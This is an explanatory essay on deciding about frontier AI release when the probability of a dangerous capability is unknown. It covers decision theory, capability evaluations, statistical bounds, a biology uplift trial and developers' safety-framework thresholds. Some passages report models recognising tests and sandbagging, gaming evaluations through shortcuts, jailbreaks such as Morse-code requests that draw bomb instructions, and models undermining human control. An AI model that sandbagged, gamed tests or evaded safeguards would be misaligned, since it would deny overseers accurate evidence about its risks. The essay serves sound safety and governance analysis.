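# How AI developers and regulators decide when the probability of a dangerous capability is unknown

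## Risks with a known probability and risks without one

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, chiefly to keep people from using it to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company did not know whether the model could give serious help with such a weapon, but could not rule it out. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, gives no estimate of how likely that was.

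For nearly every major AI model, someone now has to decide whether to train, release, restrict or forbid it, usually without a usable estimate of the probability that it has a dangerous capability. A capability is something a model can do when competent people prompt and equip it, whether or not it usually does it.

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models and make the first decision about release. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test the models but usually cannot stop a release. Regulators write and enforce legal duties, as the European Union does under its AI Act. Developers mostly work from a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks that states thresholds, tests and responses. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety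 commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how other leading companies followed with their own. The common idea is to test models for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has them until adequate safeguards are in place.

Regulators in older fields usually start by assessing the risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, gives the example of meat inspection in the European Union, where inspectors know which bacteria make people ill, can test for them, and examine an animal more closely if it shows a warning sign. Fry doubts that this method would work for all of AI, because some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm.

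### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from statistics (house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar instances.

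The distinction matters most to whoever bears the loss. A fire insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but losses across thousands of houses are fairly steady, so it can cover them with its premiums. Knight contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can estimate the result, but he has no set of similar enough past cases to show him how often such estimates are wrong.

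Knight did not think the boundary between the two kinds of risk was sharp, because nothing is wholly unique and anyone can group cases together by defining similarity loosely enough. An AI developer could likewise group the newest model with the many that have gone on sale without leading to a catastrophe. But the newest model can do things the others could not, so their record is weak evidence about its risks.

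### Ellsberg's urns

Knight did not expect his distinction to change how people make a single choice. He wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal. In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that most people he asked did not choose this way.

Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 red and black balls. Urn I holds them in a proportion the bettor does not know, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. People typically have no preference between the colours within either urn. But most prefer to draw from Urn II when betting on red, and they still prefer it when betting on black. If they were choosing the urn they thought more likely to win, they would have to think that red and black are both more likely in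 Urn II than in Urn I. Those beliefs would be inconsistent, because the chances of red and black must add up to 1 in each urn.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
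| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. No probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for the three colours are consistent with both preferences. The first requires *r* > *b*, and the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. The odds of both favoured bets are known, at one third for red and two thirds for black-or-yellow, whereas the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

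These choices violated the leading theory of rational decision, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a person's bets always reveal a consistent set of probabilities. Ellsberg showed people the conflict and let them reconsider. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the theory. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, thought it over and stuck with their choices.

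This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which leads someone to take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. Both urns offer a gamble for the same prize, so a person who insists on Urn II dislikes not knowing the odds. Ellsberg traced this dislike to how much information people have, how reliable it is, and whether it all points the same way. He expected the results of research and development to be a typical source of it. People who had seen one red and one black ball drawn from Urn I were slightly less reluctant to bet on it but still preferred Urn II.

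Researchers disagree about how common ambiguity aversion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls it a robust feature of many people's answers, but also cites experiments that found it rarer than textbooks suggest. Some theorists attribute it to suspicion that a stranger who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may have filled it to his own advantage. Ambiguity aversion also does not always favour caution with AI. It would favour withholding a model if the consequences of withholding it were well understood, but a developer that withholds a model useful in medicine, or leaves the field to a less careful competitor, is also choosing an option with unknown odds.

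### Three ways to lack a probability

The bettor drawing from the urn knows every possible outcome but not the proportions. AI developers and regulators often know less than that, and they can lack a probability in more than one way.

Sometimes no estimate of the probability exists. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers a biological weapon made with an AI system's help, and leaves open what it would look like, how attackers would use it, how likely it is, and how the losses would be spread. It cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack and a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. That finding applies only to those teams and to the models of that time, which current models far surpass, and nobody can derive a yearly probability of an attack from it.

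In other cases estimates exist but differ by orders of magnitude. AI researchers have publicly put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or do damage on that scale, anywhere from far below 1 percent to above 90 percent. Averaging does not help much, because the result depends on the type of average. Suppose one adviser says 1 in 10,000 and another says 9 in 10. The ordinary average is about 45 percent, while the geometric mean, a common choice for figures that differ by large multiples, is just under 1 percent. A government that forbade any project with more than a 10 percent chance of disaster would forbid this one under the first average and allow it under the second.

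The hardest case is a harmful event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues regard this as a problem beyond Knight's uncertainty, where one can at least list the events. They contrast it with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how it harms the patient, so they only need to learn how often the drug causes it at a given dose. The list of possible harms from a general-purpose AI model is incomplete, because after release users find applications and ways of prompting that the developer never tested. Imagining harms in advance can help. Under American terrorism-insurance law, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Once somebody has written down such a scenario, others can argue about its probability.

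### From capability to harm

Where a figure does exist, it often covers only one step on the way to harm. For an AI model there are at least four unknowns:

1. whether the model has the capability;
2. whether someone will use it to do harm, or the model will act on it without being asked;
3. whether the safeguards will fail;
4. how bad the harm will be.

The probability of harm is the product of the first three, with each one conditional on those before it:

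P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harmful use, given the capability) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

Multiplying by the severity then gives the expected harm. A precise estimate of one factor can still leave the probability of harm very uncertain. Suppose excellent testing puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at exactly 50 percent. The chance of a serious attempt to misuse it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and the chance that safeguards fail against such an attempt is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. The probability of harm is then between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 40. If further tests prove that the model has the capability, the range becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. Both ends double, but the top is still 5,000 times the bottom. The expected harm is even more uncertain if the severity could be anywhere from ten deaths to a million.

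The one exception is when the probability of the capability is zero. The product is then also zero, and the other unknowns no longer matter for that harm. This is a large part of why safety frameworks emphasize capability testing so much, though a test that finds nothing rarely justifies a probability of zero.

The factors also affect one another, so separate estimates cannot simply be multiplied. A model that is more useful to attackers will draw more of them, and a model that is good at hacking may help its user get around the safeguards. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 could fail in at least two ways. A user might find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the refusals and filters, and Anthropic expected people to discover new ones. Or a thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it with no filters. The likelihood of either depends on what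 attackers try next and how fast the company responds, and no test before release can measure those.

### Whether a number always exists

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in, have a serious objection to all this. The philosopher Isaac Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) describes the strict form of their view, in which a rational person is committed to one precise set of probabilities in any decision, so no probability is ever missing. Someone could offer the head of a safety team a choice between $100 if the model turns out to have the capability and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with 20 red balls in 100 is red. If she prefers the urn, they can remove red balls until she no longer cares which bet she gets. Her probability is then the share of the remaining balls that are red.

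On the Bayesian view, a decision implies a probability even if the decision-maker declines to state one. If a company judges the worst case to be a thousand times as bad as the release is good, and releases the model anyway, it has acted as though the worst case had a probability below about 1 in 1,000. On this view, the company should state that figure so that others can check it.

Bayesians also have an answer to the urn problem. A bettor who distrusts Urn I can choose a colour by flipping a fair coin. If the share of red balls is *q*, the chance of winning is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is one half whatever *q* is, so Urn I is as good as Urn II. This depends on the two colours being symmetric and on the bettor being free to bet on either. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no similar way to cancel out its ignorance of what the model can do.

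The usual reply is that the number exists but is not enough to act on. Knight had already distinguished forming an estimate from deciding how much it is worth, and he thought that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and a model might also be given a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. Another toss would not change the coin's probability. But a single test result that is ten times as likely if the model has the capability as if it lacks it would raise the model's probability to 91 percent, and an equally strong result in the other direction would lower it to 9 percent. When one test could change an estimate that much, there is good reason to run it before deciding.

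A strict Bayesian can accept that advice, since the theory has always assigned a value to gathering evidence before acting. The remaining disagreement is about decisions that cannot wait for the evidence, especially those made on behalf of other people. Unlike someone placing a bet for herself, a developer or regulator has to defend the decision to people who may hold very different probabilities and have no reason to change them. For such decisions, a probability is unquantified if there is no estimate that informed people would accept as a basis for acting, even if many of them could name a figure when pressed.

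## What an evaluation can show about a capability

Developers who lack a usable probability usually start with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Most of the reassurance they have taken from evaluations rests on the argument that a model lacks a capability if it fails a test that a model with the capability would have passed. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes it as the main reason developers were then giving for thinking their models could not cause a catastrophe.

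The logic is valid, so if the conclusion is wrong, one of the premises is false. The weaker premise is usually that a capable model would have passed, because testers cannot test the dangerous act itself. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how they can use proxy tasks instead. A red team, a group that thinks up attacks on the defenders' behalf, lists the ways someone could cause a disaster with the model. It then designs tasks that any model able to carry out those plans ought to manage, gives the model extra training on them (fine-tuning), and checks whether it still fails. For attacks on computer systems, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) splits the work into finding a software flaw and exploiting it. The developer has to show that the model does not let one class of attacker perform as well as the class above it.

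A negative test result rules out a dangerous capability only if fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, the model does not improve while people are using it, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after its release. The paper concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

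### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for something it should not provide, and it never does. Let *p* be the chance that it gives a harmful answer on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

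(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a behavior never appears in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials without the behavior bound its rate at about 1 percent, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million such trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers per billion such requests at that rate |
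|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

A model that gives harmful answers at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give none in 300 trials about 74 percent of the time. Any upper bound on the rate calculated from such a test also depends on the trials being independent and similar to what users will ask. Three hundred light rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than one trial.

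Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of questions, while the models in use answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close the gap by getting more out of each test question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. The researchers measured that chance, which they called the question's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They found that the worst questions follow a regular pattern. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the worst question among *n*, then roughly

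−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fitted to the ten worst questions in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore shrinks −log *p* by the same factor.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches −2.67 at 10,000 questions and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although a test that asked the model 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

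When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were, and large misses among the rest raised the average error to roughly a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

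The method assumes that future questions come from the same pool as the test questions, and that the pattern among the ten worst continues far beyond them. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal. They simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones means extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the pattern to hold that far but have not checked, since that would mean generating the billion questions.

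Both calculations concern how often a model does something under the conditions of the test. A thousand failures with a clumsy prompt put an upper bound on the success rate with that prompt, but the model may succeed far more often with a better one.

### Whether a capable model would have passed

Take a developer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some capability. Its test catches the capability 60 percent of the time when it is there, and never gives a false alarm. Now picture 100 such models. Twenty have the capability, and the test catches 12 of them and misses 8. The other 80 lack it and come out clean. That makes 88 clean results, 8 of them wrong:

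P(capability, given a clean result) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 9%

The clean result only about halved the probability. If the test had detected the capability 95 percent of the time when it was present, the same result would have lowered the probability to about 1 percent.

Running the same test again helps only if misses happen by chance. A second clean result would then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 9 percent to about 4 percent. But if misses happen because the prompt is poor or the model has too little time, the second run will miss the capability for the same reason, and the probability will stay at 9 percent.

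Of these numbers, evaluators are also least likely to know the 60 percent. To measure it, they would have to run the test on models they already knew had the capability, and for the most dangerous capabilities they have few or no such models. They do know several reasons why it is below 100 percent.

The most common reason an evaluation understates a capability is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on capability, because outsiders with better tools, more computing power or a better understanding of the model's strengths can exceed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that on some tasks where a model acts over many steps, differences in elicitation mattered much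 more than differences between versions of the model.

Computing power is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reran its tests with larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

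The institute also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI now recommends that evaluators report how scores change with the budget. If a score is still rising when the test stops, the model's limit is higher than that score.

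Models can also get better after the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements that people had made to finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser or letting them generate many answers and pick the best. Matching the gain from most of these improvements would have taken more than five times as much computing power in the original training, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. A test on the day of release doesn't measure what the model can do with tools that others build for it later. A developer can watch for such improvements and react while the model runs on its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights for anyone to download.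 *Restricting the Model* therefore asks for especially thorough elicitation before such a release.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers normally assume that a model is trying to do well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked them which were which. All 12 models did much better than chance, and the newest model in each company's family did better than the older ones. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has said a model might do this on a person's instructions or of its own accord.

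A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

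That evaluator was testing how the model tends to behave, and test awareness undermines this kind of evaluation most. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A correct answer to a hard problem shows ability even if the model knows it is being tested. A wrong answer is more ambiguous, because the model may have failed on purpose, and the inability argument relies on wrong answers.

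### Tests that stand in poorly for the real task

A proxy task can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A model can look more capable if test questions have leaked into its training data or if it finds a shortcut to a passing score, Anthropic warns in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard. METR looks for such shortcuts by having software, and then people, review suspicious runs. In an inability argument, these faults cause false alarms, which have drawbacks but do not make a dangerous model look safe.

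Other faults make a model look less capable than it is. The same paper criticises tests that ask the model only one question, since a model that refuses at first may comply after several follow-up questions. A written test can also leave out things a determined user would do, such as trying again after a failed experiment.

In biology, a proxy can be far from the task it stands for. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was doing better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether that would help an amateur in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual. This gap mattered little while models still failed such questions, because a model that could not answer them was unlikely to coach someone through the work. Once models passed, developers no longer had that evidence that the models were unlikely to help.

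### When the model passes everything

Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. When Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it said that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the passing scores aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

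Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the developer starts with a 20 percent probability that the model has the dangerous capability. If every model with the capability passes the test, and so do 90 percent of the models without it, a pass raises the probability only to about 22 percent. A pass was more informative when the test was hard enough that models without the capability failed. A failure would still be informative, but new models no longer fail.

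Tests that measure capability on a scale also become imprecise when a model succeeds at nearly every task. METR also estimates time horizons, the length of software task that a model has a given chance of completing, usually 50 percent. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and it needs failures to find where the curve falls. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval was 60 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI had the same problem with its hacking tests. Its longest narrow task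 takes a person 12 hours, and two models released in spring 2026 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, so the upper error bars on their scores were very wide.

Writing harder tests is slow and expensive. The METR researcher's post estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of devising the tasks. By the time the tests are ready, models may already be able to pass them. The post predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. The alternatives it considers include expert forecasts, surveys of researchers, outside audits, and trials in which people try to do the real work with a model's help.

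### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of that kind in biology ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

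Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers gave participants goals without instructions, and a stock list that included materials they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

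Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

On smaller measures the AI group did somewhat better. In cell culture 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a separate Bayesian analysis, which they added after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals happen to share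 an upper end.)

The researchers chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8 percent of participants would finish without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Far fewer people finished, and the experts they surveyed had also expected more success. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It was less sensitive to an effect of that size than the 60 percent test in the earlier example, so its null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. It is better evidence against a very large effect on people like the participants.

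It is uncertain how far the result applies to anyone else. The trial measured the models together with their users, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and a specialised biology tool released later makes far fewer such errors. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, which participants did not have to do. The trial also does not show how much the models would help trained biologists, who are better placed to spot a model's mistakes.

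The AI group received two stronger models too late to use them for most of the work: OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models participants had mostly used were no longer the leading ones. Anthropic gives this delay as one reason such trials have not settled its doubts about biological risk.

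A trial like this is hard to finish before the model it tests is released. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a co-author of the trial, says that companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The cost of $1.9 million was a smaller obstacle than finding people who could organise it. The paper proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quick tests that developers apply to each model in between. If a trial showed that a released model was more dangerous than the quick tests had suggested, its developer could tighten the safeguards, but not if the model's weights were already public, because the developer could no longer change the copies in circulation.

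## Capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

A test result can settle a decision only if someone has set a threshold beforehand, meaning the result that would change the decision. Developers and regulators have set thresholds for four quantities: computing power, capability, contribution to a particular disaster, and risk.

A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic went into training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, extra duties apply to a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). A developer can forecast that total before training starts, but two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

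A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs specified safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets one for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons.

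To set an outcome threshold, a developer starts with a possible disaster and works back to how a model could contribute to it. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists outcomes such as large-scale casualties or heavy financial losses from attacks on popular software. For the financial losses, Meta describes a threat scenario in which an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take human experts a month or more, for much less money or time than they would need without it. Testers then assess whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario.

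A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that no AI developer had published a limit combining probability and severity by late 2025.

### Using a risk limit to choose a capability threshold

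*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for putting risk first. A risk limit concerns harm directly, while compute and capability are only proxies for it. It also allows comparison between dangers. A company's threshold for biology may tolerate far more expected deaths than its threshold for hacking, and nobody will notice unless both are expressed in the same units. A company that fixes its limit in advance also cannot see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable after all.

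The main objection to risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to count, and the necessary information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A company that has to stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Capability tests have all the faults described in the previous section, but Koessler and colleagues judge their results much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

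They therefore recommend using both. A company should state a risk limit, use it as one input when choosing capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. They also criticise how companies had been choosing thresholds. Companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance where attackers have no access to the model.

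### A worked example

Suppose a developer worries that its model will help small groups of novices carry out a biological attack. All the figures in this example are invented except where noted. Koessler and colleagues' method has three steps.

The developer begins with a risk limit. It will accept an added chance of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that its model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people. (This is the level that Koessler and colleagues cite as unacceptable to British regulators for 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances, so it is lenient.)

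Next it models the path from the capability to the harm. It assumes that one group every ten years makes a serious attempt, and that a group which completes the laboratory work has a 1 in 100 chance of managing everything else. Without AI, 5 percent of such groups would complete the laboratory work. If *q* is the share that would complete it with the model's help, then

added risk per year = 0.1 × 0.01 × (*q* − 0.05)

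Finally, it finds the capability at which the added risk reaches the limit. Setting the right-hand side to 0.0001 gives *q* = 0.15. The threshold is therefore the ability to raise novices' success in the laboratory from 5 percent to 15 percent. Testers could look for this increase in a trial like the one with 153 novices, though they would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

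| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Threshold if the value is ten times higher | Threshold if it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | Value judgement | No model could reach it | 6% |
| Serious attempts | 0.1 a year | Guess | 6% | No model could reach it |
| Chance that the rest of the plan works | 1 in 100 | Guess | 6% | No model could reach it |
| Laboratory success without AI | 5% | Measurable in a trial | 60% | 10.5% |

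A developer can measure only the last input. The others are guesses, and either could well be off by a factor of ten. An error that size in one direction would lower the threshold to 6 percent, and a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to distinguish that from 5 percent. In the other direction, *q* would have to exceed 100 percent, so the developer would never add safeguards.

The method does not remove the unquantified probability, but it lets critics see it. Someone who thinks attempts happen more than once a decade can dispute that assumption and calculate how far the threshold should move. No one can do that when a company announces a threshold without explaining how it was derived.

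The baseline also needs defining. Koessler and colleagues ask whether "without AI" should mean without any AI or without this company's AI. If it means without this company's AI, the baseline rises each time a competitor releases a capable model, and the threshold rises with it. Each company could then justify taking more risk because its competitors had done so.

### If-then commitments

A developer can make an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will not go ahead until certain safeguards are in place. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it is decades away can agree on the same rule, because it requires no estimate of when or whether a model will reach the threshold, and no safeguards until one does.

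Anthropic's original 2023 policy had this form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels with required safeguards for each, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were running.

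Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

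Other companies have also made what they commit to do at a threshold depend on their rivals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company, when judging whether its safeguards are adequate, to consider whether another public model is as capable and less protected, because releasing its own would then add little risk. That may be true of each release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least protected model sets the standard for all of them.

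An if-then commitment can also be vague about what counts as a sufficient safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 revision, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

### How the frameworks word their thresholds

The versions in the table are the newest that each company is known to have published. The oldest is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework in May to cover its legal duties, but said that the older one remained the foundation of its approach.

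| Framework | Example of a threshold | When it is unclear whether a model has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | The company gives its own judgement in a risk report every three to six months, with no test fixed in advance |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Critical" for hacking: finds unknown flaws and exploits them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | In practice, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level, and tested further |
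| Google, version 3.1 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An earlier alert threshold prompts a closer look by internal and external experts |
| Meta, version 2 | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | For hacking, a model that does well on simple tests counts as "high" risk, and stays unreleased, until harder tests are finished |

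Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds both depend on an adverb. Two careful people with the same test results could disagree about whether a model helps "significantly", and the wording would not settle the disagreement. Applying Google's phrase "expected harm" strictly requires estimating a probability, which a capability threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Meta has the clearest rule for handling uncertainty, at least for hacking, because it assumes the worse answer until the harder tests are done. It can also rate a model "critical", its top rating, if the model uniquely enables a threat scenario and brings new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot bound.

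Google's thresholds handle uncertainty inconsistently. The threshold for models that might evade oversight applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control, so doubt alone is enough. The thresholds for weapons and hacking apply when a model provides help with those activities, and they don't specify what happens when the evidence is balanced.

Anthropic sets no fixed test because, it says, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. One of its thresholds, on AI that speeds up AI research, counts expected as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold on that basis.

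### Limits stated as test scores

Developers could replace the adverbs in their thresholds with numbers. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set numerical limits on benchmark results in a draft of its framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those limits on hacking evaluations. Stelling and colleagues point out that the final framework, published in August, left the limits out.

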